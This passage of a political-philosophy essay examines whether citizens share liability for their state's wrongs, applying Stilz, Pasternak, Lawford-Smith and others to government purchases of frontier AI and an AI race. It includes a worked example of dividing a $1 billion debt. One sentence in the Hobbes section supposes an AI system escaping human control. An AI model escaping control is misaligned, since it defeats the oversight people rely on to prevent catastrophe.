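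Dissenters are also liable on Stilz's account, because a Londoner who marched against the war needed British law to define and protect her rights as much as the war's supporters did. Her liability doesn't depend on whether she could have influenced the decision. Nor does it depend on how she voted or what else she could have done, both of which matter on Beerbohm's account.

Stilz exempts people from liability if the state fails to secure their basic rights. Before the civil rights laws of the 1960s, the United States denied many Black citizens the vote and treated them as inferiors. Stilz regards them as victims of state policy rather than its authors, and therefore not liable for it.

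Nobody is to blame for the state's wrong merely because they are a citizen. The marcher would be open to blame only if she refused to do her share of the repair or had done something wrong herself.

### Parrish's version

John Parrish (2009) had reached similar conclusions two years earlier in *Collective responsibility and the state*. He also holds that citizens authorize the state, but he starts from their needs rather than from a right to freedom. Almost everyone needs collective defence, law enforcement, economic coordination and basic services, and only a state can supply them. Someone who needs these things is like a client with the state as their agent, and has to take responsibility for what the agent does. The authority is general, so the state doesn't need fresh permission for each decision.

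Parrish treats dissenters more leniently than Stilz does, holding them less liable than people who supported the policy. Dissenters can free themselves completely only by breaking with the state for good. Enthusiasm alone creates no liability of this kind. A Frenchman who cheered the invasion of Iraq owed nothing as a citizen, because France didn't invade. By the same reasoning, the nurse could owe something for an American AI purchase that she opposed, while a Canadian who is enthusiastic about the AI race owes nothing for it.

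Parrish's version can also extend to states that aren't democracies, as Huseby notes. If the Chinese government pays Chinese labs to race, Chinese citizens might be liable on Parrish's account but not on Stilz's, since she requires a vote.

### Whether buying frontier AI could serve citizens' rights

To apply Stilz's test, we have to ask which of the citizens' rights a purchase could be meant to serve, even if it doesn't actually serve them.

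A federal department that buys GPT-6 Astra to summarize letters easily passes Stilz's test, because citizens can't exercise some of their rights against the state if nobody answers their letters. A disabled veteran who waits eight months for a response to a claim is less well protected than one who waits a week. The software may turn out to be useless, or to save less than it costs, but the department would still have acted within its authority.

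If that purchase contributed to a wrong, the nurse would therefore owe her share of the repair, regardless of how she voted or what she wrote to her representative. Stilz's argument links her to the purchase much more firmly than Beerbohm's does. But it doesn't change how much the purchase contributed to the race, and buying ready-made models probably contributes very little.

The Pentagon's development contracts are more like the war in Iraq. Officials fear that a hostile government will get powerful AI first, and they pay American labs to help prevent it. They may be wrong about the rival's progress, or about whether more American effort makes anyone safer. But their judgement is still about how to protect citizens, so it can bind them in Stilz's sense.

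Other purchases would be unauthorized. An official who steered a contract to a lab in return for a bribe would be like a guardian gambling with his ward's money. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is harder to classify. Judge Lin found illegal retaliation, and nobody's right to freedom includes a right to punish critics. Yet the appeals court in Washington accepted the Pentagon's doubts about Claude's reliability, which concern national defence. The same decision to change suppliers could be authorized or unauthorized depending on why officials made it, and citizens may never learn the reason.

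### When the state stakes its citizens' own lives

The invasion of Iraq mostly endangered Iraqis, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI could also kill the nurse. Hobbes defines the right of nature as each person's liberty to use their power to preserve their own life. It would be strange if people who set up a state to keep themselves alive thereby authorized it to gamble with their lives. If they didn't authorize that, the nurse looks like a victim of the gamble, and she shouldn't be liable for it.

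Hobbes's own account rules out this argument. He allows a subject, on grounds of self-preservation, to disobey an order to kill or wound herself, to let an attacker kill her, or to go without food, air or medicine. But this limits only what she must do, and doesn't change what she has authorized. As he writes, "by allowing him to kill me, I am not bound to kill myself". For Hobbes, Uriah was still an author of his own death. On this view the nurse could refuse to take part in a lethal AI experiment, but the government's purchases would be hers even if they killed her.

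Hobbes also thinks that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. If an AI system escaped human control and the government could no longer protect anybody, the duty to obey would lapse, along with any liability that depends on it. But this would happen only after the catastrophe, when there might be no state left to collect the money. Until then the government protects the nurse from burglars and foreign armies, so she can't use this exception to refuse to pay for prevention.

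Stilz can set a stricter limit than Hobbes, because she thinks citizens authorize only what could be an interpretation of their rights. Even so, putting their lives at risk doesn't automatically exceed the state's authority. Governments build motorways knowing people will die on them. Some keep nuclear weapons, which put every citizen's life at risk, on the theory that deterrence makes war less likely. Even if that theory is wrong, it is plainly about how to keep citizens safe.

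The size of the risk also matters. Suppose again that all US public purchases from the labs caused 100 expected deaths. Even if all the dead were American, each of about 340 million Americans would face an extra risk of one in 3.4 million. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year, a risk of about one in 8,500. If a people could consent to that risk, they could also consent to the much smaller one from the purchases, provided they got something worthwhile in return.

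No people could consent to the race in Gan's scenario merely to get advanced AI sooner. The threat of a rival's victory could justify racing only if racing made citizens safer than not racing would, and a race with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe protects hardly anyone from a rival.

Kant adds a condition about how the state decides. In *The Science of Right*, he holds that citizens must consent, through their representatives, to each declaration of war before the state may demand their services in something so dangerous. Their consent to a general power to make war isn't enough.

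A plan to race to superhuman AI would resemble a war in this respect, although the state wouldn't be ordering the nurse to fight. Her position would be worse than a conscript's in one way, because Hobbes lets a soldier send a substitute to battle, but nobody can send a substitute to face a global catastrophe. So if an administration used its ordinary budget to join the labs in such a plan, without a specific vote in Congress, a follower of Kant would have good reason to deny that citizens had authorized it. Congress doesn't need to vote specifically on a licence for software that summarizes letters.

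#### Victims who are also authors

Citizens may still count as authors of what their state does, even when it endangers them. Suppose a trustee invests a family's money in a tannery that poisons the river from which the family and their neighbours drink. The family's illness doesn't settle whether their fund owes the neighbours anything. If the trustee acted within his powers, the fund may have to compensate the neighbours, but if he exceeded them, he should do so with his own money.

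The farmer in Malawi is in the same position as the neighbours. She can accept that Americans were in danger too and still ask them to help reduce the risk their state imposed on her. The nurse would be released from liability if the purchase exceeded the state's authority, but her own danger is only part of the evidence for that.

The nurse also differs from the people Stilz exempts, such as Black Americans under segregation, who had to live under laws that denied them equal standing. The risk of a global catastrophe falls on American citizens more or less alike, so it resembles a war tax that everyone pays. She would have a much better claim to exemption if the government sheltered only favoured citizens in bunkers and excluded her.

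The self-preservation limit therefore probably releases citizens from liability for an all-out race they never approved, but not from liability for ordinary purchases. This result is awkward because such a race would add much more to the danger than ordinary purchases would.

### Huseby on wrongs outside the mandate

Huseby thinks basing citizens' liability on authorization leaves too many victims without compensation. Someone who lets an investor manage his money has to accept her losses on the stock market, but not liability for insider trading she does without his knowledge, because she had no mandate to break the law. A state that fights an illegal war, as in Iraq, has likewise exceeded its mandate, so Stilz can't hold its citizens liable.

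Stilz's appeal to our need for a state doesn't answer this objection. Most people would rather have a flawed state than none, but Huseby points out that they would also prefer a decent state to a flawed one. He sees no reason why the first preference should authorize an unjust war when the second counts against it.

The best reply is that a mandate to judge what the law requires also covers mistaken judgments. If citizens could disown every decision that later proved unlawful, each would again be acting on a private view of what the law required, and the state exists to replace those private views. This reply works well for honest mistakes, and Huseby himself allows, in a note, that citizens might be liable when their state acts unjustly "in spotless good faith". But it doesn't show that citizens are liable when their government knows it is breaking the law.

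Huseby also argues that segregation poses a dilemma for Stilz. If white citizens in the 1950s authorized the laws that oppressed their Black neighbours, then a state can be legitimate while denying some of its people equality. If they didn't, the victims have no claim against them as citizens. He wants a theory that avoids both results.

#### Ability to pay and incentives

Huseby proposes a different basis for liability where authorization fails. People who are morally responsible for a harm should pay first. If they can't or won't, the cost should go to others who can bear it, since otherwise the victims will. Among these others, citizens of the state that did the harm should usually pay before anyone else, because the prospect of paying gives them a reason to keep their government in check. He makes exceptions when the citizens are much poorer than other possible payers, or when the victims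 are better off than the citizens.

If racing is wrong, the labs should pay for prevention before the nurse does. Taxpayers would pay only if the labs and responsible officials did not cover the full cost.

Americans are richer than most of the people at risk, so they would be better able to bear the cost. But liability would give them little incentive to monitor the government, since a charge of a few cents would give the nurse no reason to read procurement notices. Huseby says that where the incentive is weak, liability should pass to whoever else is able to bear it. Charging citizens for failing to restrain the AI race as a whole might have more effect. But that liability would have little to do with the purchase, because it could be just as great if the government had never bought an AI model.

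### Begby on how few wrongs qualify

Begby (2012), in *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars*, grants that Stilz's argument may be cogent but thinks it applies to almost nothing, because it could cover only acts that are unjustified but excusable. If a deranged man points an unloaded gun at you and you injure him to save yourself, your act is unjustified because there was no real threat, but excusable because you had every reason to think there was one. Begby doubts that the invasion of Iraq, or any other case in recorded history, was a mistake of this sort.

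Munro replies that Begby has misread Stilz. Stilz asks whether a war was the kind of act that could be an exercise of citizens' rights, and doesn't require the government to have had good evidence for it. Without that requirement, her account applies to more cases, but it is harder to see why citizens should be liable. They might accept liability for an honest error, but it is less obvious that they should when ministers barely checked whether the weapons existed.

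AI purchases may meet Begby's stricter condition more often than wars do. An official who knows that experts disagree widely about the danger, and who judges that one more software licence won't add to it, could be wrong but have a good excuse. It is less clear that the Pentagon's contracts meet the condition, because outsiders can't tell how carefully its officials vetted the labs' models.

### Munro on obeying and paying

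A state can deserve obedience without being entitled to charge its citizens for its wrongs. Munro accepts that British people had reason to support their state in 2003, because life without it would have been far worse. But Britain would not have collapsed if one of them had refused to contribute to reparations for Iraq. He concludes that the duty to pay needs a separate basis in justice.

He adds that Stilz's own test counts against her. People can't consent to the violation of others' rights, because they have no right to violate them. A government that taxes its citizens to fund an unjust war therefore wrongs them, and it wrongs them again if it taxes them for the repairs.

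A defender of Stilz can answer part of this. Citizens do have a right to defend themselves, and nobody can use that right without sometimes making mistakes. The British government also claimed to be exercising its own citizens' rights, which is a reason to hold British opponents of the war liable and not German ones. But this answer again depends on the mistake being honest.

Munro sketches a modified account that makes this explicit. Soldiers and police officers have to act on imperfect evidence, and few people would take such jobs if they had to pay personally for every reasonable mistake. Free and equal citizens could therefore agree to share the cost, as long as the state had taken proper care to avoid wronging anyone. Munro doubts that any existing state has ever met this standard, and he doesn't endorse the account in the end.

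It would fit AI purchasing quite well. If an agency commissioned independent tests, considered how its money might affect the race and still got it wrong, the nurse would owe her share. If it signed without checking either, the people at fault should pay first, and the case for charging her would be weaker. The drawback is that victims of a careless agency might receive less compensation than victims of a careful one.

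### Steinhoff's redundancy objection

Steinhoff argues that Stilz's theory usually makes no difference to what citizens must do. Stilz holds that citizens of a democratic legal state must obey its laws. If the state passes a law taxing them to compensate Iraqis, they must pay because it is the law, and they would have to pay even if the state had never harmed an Iraqi. If a law forbids them to pay, they must not. Stilz's account affects their duties only when the state leaves the matter to them.

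Stilz replies that it doesn't matter whether the state has set up a payment scheme. If it hasn't, she says, citizens should campaign for one, or perhaps pay on their own initiative. Steinhoff then asks why they would have that duty if the state prohibited payment, given that her account starts from a duty to obey.

He is right that a law can be enough to make people pay, but that doesn't explain why a legislature should charge them. A legislator deciding whether to tax Ohioans for AI safety research needs to know whether they owe the money. On Stilz's account, the nurse can also act before any such law exists, by pressing for a publicly funded programme of prevention or a binding limit on pace.

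### Protection without permission

One of Steinhoff's objections concerns an imagined Philosopher's Protection Agency, which enrols him against his will, collects money from him and protects him better than his state does. The agency mistakenly but reasonably concludes that his neighbour is planning to shoot him, and takes the neighbour's gun. If needing protection were enough for authorization, Steinhoff would have to help compensate the neighbour. He thinks that is absurd, because he never authorized the agency to do anything.

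A restaurant owner who can vote on which Godfather will extort money from him doesn't authorize the extortion by choosing the lesser evil. Steinhoff says the same about voting for a government.

Stilz replied that she relies on Kant's view that we have a duty to respect other people's freedom, and can do so adequately only under a common system of law. This does distinguish a state from the agency, which protects one group of people according to its own view of their interests. Steinhoff's neighbour has no standing in it and no reason to accept its judgement. An AI lab that raced to protect everyone from a worse lab would be in much the same position as the agency, because the nurse wouldn't have authorized it, however good its intentions.

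Steinhoff tries to avoid the reply with the example of an agency that forces people to respect the rights of foreigners, and he points out that such agencies could also guarantee liberties and hold elections. But the more an agency makes the same laws for everyone and treats them as equals, the more it becomes a state, and the less absurd it seems that its members should share its debts.

The objection still has some force even then. Steinhoff's philosopher says clearly that he doesn't want to belong, and on Stilz's account this makes no difference to what he owes. A citizen who feels that her country's decisions are her own owes the same as one who regards its government as an occupying power, as long as the government secures the basic rights of both.

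## Pasternak's account of sharing the state's costs

Avia Pasternak thinks these two citizens may owe different amounts, because she thinks it matters how people regard their own membership. In earlier work, she asked the narrower question of whether citizens of a democracy that has to pay for an injustice should pay according to how closely each was associated with the policy, or all pay the same.

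In *Sharing the costs of political injustices*, Pasternak (2011) accepts that proportional sharing fits the principle of fairness. A minister who pushed the policy through would pay more than a voter who liked it, and someone who marched against it might pay nothing. Under equal sharing, all three would pay the same. Equal sharing still has many supporters among philosophers and in political practice, and Pasternak sets out to defend it for at least some democracies.

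Pasternak's defence relies on associative obligations, which are duties that come from a relationship, such as friendship, and don't depend on a promise. She argues that citizenship in some democracies is valuable in itself, partly because citizens form worthy political goals and carry them out together. In her view, people who share in that good have an obligation to accept equal shares of the cost when a policy turns out to be unjust.

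Friends on holiday often split the bill for a bad hotel equally, even if one of them chose it and another argued against it. Someone who insisted on exact shares would seem to care more about money than about the friendship. Citizens may have a similar reason not to haggle over each person's share of what their state owes.

Pasternak's argument fits a software contract poorly, because hardly anyone outside the GSA helped form the goal of buying OpenAI's models at half price. A defender could say that citizens share a broader goal, such as a government that answers its letters, but then almost anything a government buys would count as something citizens had worked out together.

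### What makes someone an intentional citizen

Ten years later, in *Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States*, Pasternak based citizens' liability on what they do and intend. An intentional citizen takes part in the state as a member and doesn't regard membership as alien or forced.

Pasternak takes her idea of participation from Kutz, who requires only that people intend to do their part in a collective act, even one they dislike. She also counts people who merely recognise that what they do helps bring about the outcome. Schwenkenbecher describes Pasternak's example of a pacifist scientist whose laboratory is funded by the defence ministry. The scientist is a co-author of the state's military actions because she knows what her work is for.

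Citizens can take part in a policy without knowing about it, because they need only intend to support the state as a body that can make decisions and carry them out. Everyone knows that a state sets its own goals and will sometimes choose ones that many citizens reject. Pasternak therefore thinks that even a protester usually sees herself as helping to maintain a state that may do things she opposes.

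The nurse in Ohio obeys the law, pays her taxes and votes, and she understands that this helps keep the government running. She doesn't need to think about this every time she stops at a red light. On Pasternak's account, she can truthfully say "We did this" about the agreement with OpenAI, even though she had never heard of it.

#### Why taking part should cost anything

Pasternak compares acting with others to a gamble, because we knowingly give up full control over what they do and how things turn out. We expect a share of the credit if the joint effort goes well, so we should accept a share of the burden if it doesn't. Suppose three neighbours sell cakes at a school fair and one forgets to mention the nuts. If a child falls ill and the careless neighbour can't afford the whole medical bill, the other two should help, since they would each have taken a third of the profit.

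The philosopher Stephanie Collins, reviewing the book, doubts that people who act together give up control, since they never had full control over one another. In her view, they usually join forces to improve their odds by gaining some influence over an outcome that none of them could affect alone.

Collins is right that the nurse doesn't lose control over national defence by voting, because she never had any. But people can gain influence by acting together and still know that the others may misuse what they build. The neighbours made more money together than they would have made alone, and they still seem to owe the medical bill. Collins's objection is stronger against dividing the costs equally. If people take part to gain influence, someone who gained very little has a reason to pay less than someone who gained a lot.

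### Taking part without having joined

The nurse never chose to be an American. In *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, Pasternak points out that people often think they have important obligations to groups they never decided to join, such as families and religions. She thinks they are right, as long as they don't see their membership as alien or imposed on them against their will.

Under Pasternak's test, people participate genuinely if they could stop at a reasonable cost and don't, or if they would carry on even if they could stop at such a cost. The second condition resembles John Locke's example of a man who is carried asleep into a locked room, wakes beside a friend he has longed to see, and is glad to stay. In a 2013 article that Munro examines, Pasternak counted a worse-paid job and fewer friends nearby as reasonable costs of leaving a country, and having to work illegally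 or being unable to feed one's children as unreasonable ones.

The test excludes people whose state forces them to take part, as East Germany did by preventing its people from leaving. It also excludes people whose state has brainwashed them, and people who feel deeply alienated from their state and would leave if they could.

#### Munro's forced choice

Under the 2013 version, a citizen who wanted to avoid liability had to leave or show publicly, consistently and credibly that she rejected her citizenship. Munro objects that this forces people to choose between paying their share of the state's debts and bearing the burdens of rejecting their country. The nurse never agreed to face that choice, so her decision to stay can't make it fair to charge her.

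Suppose a stranger mows your lawn and then demands $20 unless you drive to his office and fill in a form. The drive might be reasonable, but you don't owe him $20 for staying at home.

The test of what people would do if they were free to leave partly answers Munro's objection, since it doesn't treat staying as consent. Someone who would choose to be American even if she could easily become Canadian hasn't lost much by being unable to choose. But Munro also asks why participants should owe anything at all. He thinks Pasternak takes the claim that they do from Kutz without explaining it, and he considers two explanations.

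One justification is that participants owe the victims something because they helped cause the harm. Munro thinks that what they owe should then vary with how responsible each of them is, which conflicts with dividing the costs equally. The other justification is that members have given the group permission to charge them, as shareholders do when they invest in a company. This allows an equal division, but a state can't get such permission from people who never chose to join.

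#### Resenting what one intends

Jubb points out that people can intend to do things they resent. A man may resent visiting his mother-in-law every Sunday and still fully intend to go. Someone who resents an activity may therefore still be taking part in it.

Pasternak can reply that a man who would stop taking part as soon as his wife let him is not taking part genuinely. This keeps her account consistent but makes liability depend on feelings that people don't fully control. Jubb adds that exempting resentful citizens from liability may not give people overall more control over what they have to bear, because the victims may then have to cover their own losses.

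### Surveys of attachment to the state

If liability depends on how people regard their citizenship, assigning it requires evidence of their attitudes. Pasternak uses international surveys of, for example, how attached people feel to their country. She infers from the answers that intentional citizenship is very common in democracies.

Collins thinks the answers could mean something else. Someone may feel strongly attached to her country as a fate she has to accept, yet still leave if she could do so without giving up too much. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 per cent of people in a country say they feel attached to it, but a fifth of those would leave if they could. Then only 72 per cent would be genuine participants. Collins would like surveys to measure genuine participation directly. A better question might be, "If you could move your home, job and family to any country, would you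 still want to be a citizen of this one?"

The word "country" adds another difficulty, because Pasternak's account requires people to accept their membership of a state, which is what signs the contracts. A man who loves the Ohio River, his baseball team and the way his neighbours talk, but regards the federal government as a nuisance, would still tell a pollster that he felt very attached to America.

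#### Minorities in democracies

Attachment is weaker among some groups, including national minorities such as Scots, Catalans and Quebecers, and oppressed minorities such as African Americans. Collins adds Indigenous Australians and Māori. Some members of these groups are not intentional citizens, so on Pasternak's account, democracies such as the United States, Britain, Spain and Canada infringe those members' rights by charging everyone equally. Pasternak thinks states can justify this, but Collins is less confident that they can justify it to people they have alienated, sometimes by force.

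Stilz would treat many of these people differently, because she exempts Black Americans only until the state secures their basic rights. On Pasternak's account, a Black American who has the vote today could still be exempt if she sees the state as an alien power, perhaps because of how the police treat her. Pasternak's account seems to take her experience more seriously, but the state has no practical way to exempt her from a cost it pays out of general taxation.

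### Why most citizens of non-democracies are exempt

The United Nations Compensation Commission awarded about $52.4 billion for losses from Iraq's 1990 invasion of Kuwait. Pasternak thinks it is unjust to make ordinary Iraqis pay such a debt. Many of them took part in their state by serving in the army, attending rallies or informing on dissidents. But Saddam Hussein's government subjected them to extreme propaganda and repression. Most therefore had no real chance to reflect on their citizenship, and they had every reason to see it as forced on them.

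Surveys are little help in undemocratic states. All the Qataris in one survey said they saw themselves as part of their country, but Pasternak doubts that the figure reflects genuine participation. She allows that such a state could have intentional citizens, but only if it has plenty of participation, little repression and good access to information. Collins asks whether outsiders should ever make this judgement, since Pasternak otherwise lets people's own view of their membership decide.

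If China's government pays Chinese labs to race, most Chinese citizens would therefore owe nothing on this ground, and the government would need a different justification for making them pay.

Pasternak's argument also applies only if the state is democratic both when it does wrong and when it pays. That could matter for AI, since decades may pass between a purchase and the damage. If American democracy collapsed in the meantime, the nurse's children would not inherit the debt through intentional citizenship.

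### Why blame comes first

Although Pasternak defends equal sharing, she regards it as second best. If a state can practicably charge people according to how much each is to blame, it should do that. Otherwise it should work through a series of fallbacks, which Collins sets out roughly as follows:

1. If the wrong came from a reasonable attempt to protect residents' rights, all residents should pay roughly equal shares.
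2. If the residents are rich and the wrong was egregious, they can again pay equal shares.
3. If some residents benefited from the wrong, they should pay.
4. If the residents have a special relationship with the victims, such as shared citizenship, all of them should pay equal shares.
5. If none of these applies, the state may charge all its genuine intentional citizens equally.

Pasternak thinks that charging citizens according to how much they are to blame is almost never practical. There are seldom enough blameworthy people to cover the full cost of the harm, and public blame has bad social and political effects. Working out how much blame each person deserves also takes resources that the state needs for its other duties.

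Equal sharing can be second best even if it wrongs nobody who willingly takes part, because a person can owe money and still have a good claim that somebody else should pay first. If a woman guarantees her brother's loan, for example, the bank is entitled to her money when he can't repay it, but it ought to ask him first.

Collins finds the case against blame less convincing. Pasternak wants international policymakers to get better at taking money from the rulers of repressive states. If they can learn to, Collins asks, why shouldn't democracies use the same methods on their own officials? It should be easier to find out who did what in a democracy, where courts and public records are usually better.

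Where a purchase falls on the list depends on how bad it was. A secret plan to gamble with millions of lives would be egregious. Since Americans are also rich, the second fallback would let the state charge them all equally, however alienated they felt. An ordinary software order is hardly egregious. If it contributed to a wrong at all, and no earlier fallback applied, the state would have to rely on intentional citizenship. The attitudes Pasternak analyses may therefore matter most when citizens owe the least money.

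### Three ways to divide $1 billion

In an invented example, a democracy of 1,000 citizens helped create a serious risk from AI and now owes $1 billion for prevention and compensation. Ten citizens are officials who designed the policy, 400 supported it, 400 were bystanders who paid no attention, and 190 opposed it. The opponents are fairly rich and the bystanders fairly poor. To divide the bill by association, the state gives each official 40 points, each supporter three, each bystander one and each opponent none, and charges $500,000 a point.

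| Group | Citizens | Equal share, each | By tax paid, each | By association, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 10 | $1 million | $2 million | $20 million |
| Supporters | 400 | $1 million | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Bystanders | 400 | $1 million | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Opponents | 190 | $1 million | $2 million | Nothing |

The shares are this large only because the country has so few taxpayers. If 150 million taxpayers split $1 billion equally, each share would be $6.67.

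The state needs only a list of citizens to charge everyone equally. If we think people should pay according to their part in the policy, this rule overcharges each opponent by $1 million and each bystander by $500,000, and undercharges each official by $19 million. It is also hard on the poor, since a bystander and a rich supporter get the same bill.

The state can divide the bill by tax paid, using records it already has. This charges bystanders less, but it charges opponents twice as much as supporters, because opponents earn more. Together, opponents pay $380 million for a policy they tried to stop. Someone who thinks citizens should pay what they can afford won't regard this as an overcharge.

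Dividing the bill by association requires far more information. The state has to know what each person did, and perhaps what they thought, and someone has to decide whether an official deserves 40 points or 20. A secret ballot hides how people voted, and everyone has a reason to say they were opposed. If 100 supporters pass as opponents, the price of a point rises to about $588,000. Each honest supporter then pays about $265,000 more, and each bystander about $88,000 more.

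The officials may also be unable to pay. If each has only $2 million, the state is $180 million short, which illustrates Pasternak's worry that the people to blame can rarely cover the whole cost. Spreading the shortfall equally over the other 990 citizens, including the opponents, would add about $182,000 to each bill. A state that starts by dividing the cost according to association can therefore easily end up dividing much of it equally.

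Association isn't quite the same as blame, either. A supporter who read everything she could find and honestly concluded that the policy would make people safer is closely associated with it but may not be at fault. A bystander who ignored obvious warnings might deserve more criticism than that supporter. A rule based on blame would require even more information than the one in the table.

Pasternak's own rule would divide the bill equally among genuine intentional citizens. If 50 of the 1,000 rejected their membership, the other 950 would pay about $1.05 million each, or $53,000 more than before. Exempting a small minority therefore wouldn't cost the others much, but identifying the right 50 would be difficult, because an exemption worth $1 million would give everyone a reason to claim to feel alienated. Miklósi (2024), in *Reconsidering the Capacity Principle*, notes that Pasternak doesn't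 adjust the shares to how far each person meets the conditions for intentional citizenship, so someone who barely meets them pays as much as an enthusiastic citizen.

Real governments seldom divide costs equally among citizens. Collins points out that they cut public services, raise taxes or borrow, and each method affects people differently. If the small democracy closed its clinics to pay the $1 billion, the poorest bystanders would suffer most, even though nobody had decided to charge them more. She doubts that intentional citizenship can justify this unequal burden.

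### Who counts as taking part

Schwenkenbecher asks how much awareness Pasternak requires. Some people pay their taxes and don't shoplift out of habit or because they fear what the neighbours would say, and they may never think of this as supporting a state. Kutz requires people to be reflectively aware of how their part contributes to what the group does. Pasternak seems to agree, but she also says that active consciousness isn't necessary, and Schwenkenbecher can't tell where she sets the threshold.

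One answer is to consider what people would say if asked. A man who has never thought about why he pays tax would probably say that it keeps the government going. That awareness could be enough to hold him liable, though not to blame him. But a person who obeys only to avoid punishment may sincerely say that he isn't trying to support anything.

Criminals pose a more embarrassing problem for Pasternak's account. A gangster relies on the police to keep the streets safe for his family and pays just enough tax to avoid attention, but he doesn't intend to support the state. If intentional citizenship is the only ground for sharing the state's costs, he seems to owe nothing when it has to pay for its wrongs, and a law-abiding nurse would have to pay part of his share. Pasternak could exclude him from her account and make him pay on some other ground.

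People can also feel alienated for bad reasons. Schwenkenbecher mentions the Red Army Faction, a West German terrorist group whose members were mostly middle class, and people who believed that governments had invented COVID-19 to control them. If subjective alienation is enough for an exemption, someone who believes that federal agencies are using ChatGPT to read his mind may owe less than a neighbour who has the facts right. Schwenkenbecher suggests that alienation should exempt people only if they have taken proper care in judging their relationship with the state. This would exclude the conspiracy theorist, but someone would have to decide whose alienation was reasonable, and the state would have a conflict of interest in doing so because it wants the money.

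### Belonging to the state and doing what it does

Steinhoff, responding to the 2013 article, thinks that Pasternak confuses belonging to a group with taking part in what it does. A soldier who willingly joined his battalion doesn't take part in a war crime it commits while he is on leave. Steinhoff also imagines a juror who votes to convict a serial killer while the other 11 vote to acquit. The law frees the defendant because the jury can't agree, and he kills again. Steinhoff thinks the 11 jurors would be lying if they said "we let him go" and included the one who voted guilty.

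His most elaborate example concerns two women in Sudan who join a corporation that owns a private army, because members can elect the chief executive. They vote for the least bad candidate, who wins and invades Liberia. The women meet all of Pasternak's conditions, but it seems absurd for Liberians to have a claim against them when they joined to prevent such invasions.

These examples are stronger objections to authorship than to liability. In the earlier example of the block of flats, the owner who voted for the roof repair still had to pay for the damaged car, but it would be strange to call her the author of the neglect. She owes the money because the owners share the building's costs, and she bought her flat on those terms. The Sudanese women agreed to no such terms. Citizens are in between, because they share their state's costs in every other matter, but most never agreed to the terms.

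Pasternak tries to close the gap that Steinhoff describes by defining citizens' intentions broadly. If citizens mean to support whatever the state decides by its usual procedures, each decision is part of what they are supporting. But someone who intends to keep an institution going may have no intention about most of what it does. A woman who pays her library subscription supports the library's power to choose its books, but it would be a stretch to say she took part in buying a particular cookery book.

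### Whether the account says anything about AI purchases

On Pasternak's account, the nurse's intention to be a citizen connects her to the deal with OpenAI in the same way it connects her to a bridge in Oregon or a federal order of paper clips. Her views on AI don't matter, and neither does whether she knew about the deal. The account can therefore explain why she shares the state's debts, but a separate argument is needed to show that this purchase created one.

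As a co-author of the purchase, the nurse could say "we bought it". She would share only the state's liability for contributing to the race, and couldn't say "we raced", because OpenAI decides how to develop its models.

Secrecy can be a sign that a state's decision falls outside what its citizens have agreed to support. Pasternak distinguishes shallow secrets, which hide the details of something citizens broadly accept, from deep secrets, which hide activities they would no longer regard as part of their common project. The blacked-out pages in the Pentagon's AI contracts look like shallow secrets, since Americans know that the military conceals much of what it buys. A hidden programme to build superhuman AI at a high risk of catastrophe would be a deep secret, and citizens wouldn't be its authors.

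Citizens can also accept membership conditionally. Suppose a woman willingly accepts her citizenship, but only as long as her government doesn't knowingly gamble with millions of lives. She writes to her senators and campaigns against such a gamble, but the government goes ahead. Pasternak would probably count her as a co-author until she rejected her membership, because she was taking part willingly when the government decided. Yet she never accepted membership of a state that would do this. Ordinary software orders wouldn't violate her condition, so she could still owe a share of their cost.

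Pasternak's account focuses on reparations, but it also suits prevention because she counts safeguards against repeating a wrong among a state's remedial duties. If helping to expose people to the risk is already a wrong, willing citizens would have to accept a share of the work on those safeguards even before anyone has died.

Citizens would also have to accept responsibility for what their government fails to do, since the same institutions that decide to buy ChatGPT also decide not to limit the AI race. If only $10 million of the small democracy's $1 billion debt came from buying AI, and the rest from failing to regulate it, each citizen would owe $10,000 for the purchases and $990,000 for the failure to regulate.

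## Accounts based on benefit or residence, and those that deny citizens' guilt

Beerbohm, Stilz and Pasternak each think something can connect the nurse in Ohio to her government's purchases, though they disagree about what. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith argues in *Not in Their Name* (2019) that ordinary citizens aren't part of the state. On her view, the nurse did nothing, good or bad, when the GSA made its deal with OpenAI.

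### Lawford-Smith on who the state is

We blame states for what they do, so Lawford-Smith thinks a state must be an agent with its own beliefs and aims. She asks whether the citizens together could be such an agent, and considers progressively looser kinds of group.

A strong group agent can reach conclusions that differ from those of its members and keep them consistent over time. A public that decided by referendum would find this hard. If its opinions were split like those of the three officials in the earlier example, it could vote that an AI model met every condition for purchase and then vote not to buy it.

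A moderate group agent needs shared goals and an agreed way to assign roles. Citizens may share a vague commitment to the rule of law, but few Americans committed themselves to buying AI at half price.

Lawford-Smith is willing to grant that citizens could form the kind of weak group Kutz describes, whose members merely intend to do their part. But she thinks millions of people with such loose ties can't control what they do together well enough to be morally answerable for it as a group.

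She concludes that the state consists of the government and the people who work for it, about 300,000 people in Australia. They share culpability for the state's wrongs according to their position and influence, so the head of the GSA would be far more culpable than a postal clerk.

Oddly, this implies that if the nurse left her private hospital for a federal veterans' hospital across the road, she would become part of the state and slightly culpable for the OpenAI deal. Lawford-Smith can point out that federal employees choose their jobs, whereas most citizens never chose their citizenship. But the clerk has no more say over AI contracts than the nurse does, and both help to keep the government running. A defender of Pasternak could say that a state has a core of decision-makers and a periphery of members who support it. That might make the nurse a member, but it wouldn't show that she deserves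 blame for decisions made at the core.

Lawford-Smith also denies that ordinary citizens are accessories. She argues that Arapeta, an imagined New Zealander who votes and canvasses for the Green Party, isn't complicit in what the party does in office, because it would have done the same without him. On her view, paying tax doesn't make someone complicit either if it makes no difference to what the government funds. Glover's bandits, who each stole a single bean from every bowl, are a problem for this test, since it would clear all of them. Pasternak and Jubb, in *Participation and Complicity in Global Injustices*, hold instead that members of a corporate body are complicit in its acts whether or not they contributed.

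#### When voters might be part of the state

Lawford-Smith also wrote *We the People* with Stephanie Collins, who disagrees with her on the question. It compares the citizenry with a reading group whose members draw up their own list of books, choose from it, want much the same thing, and can object to a choice they dislike. The more closely a country's voters resemble such a group, the stronger the case for counting them as part of the state.

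One of the two philosophers thinks most liberal democracies pass, because voters keep officials in check even without intervening, as an editor does with journalists. The other thinks few pass. Both think the most important factors are how much discretion officials have and how far citizens exchange reasons instead of merely having their votes counted.

They also agree that Switzerland passes. Its citizens vote about every three months, and some communities decide matters in open assemblies. A study of the assembly in the canton of Glarus found that one very good speech by a citizen substantially improved the chances that a challenge to the authorities would succeed.

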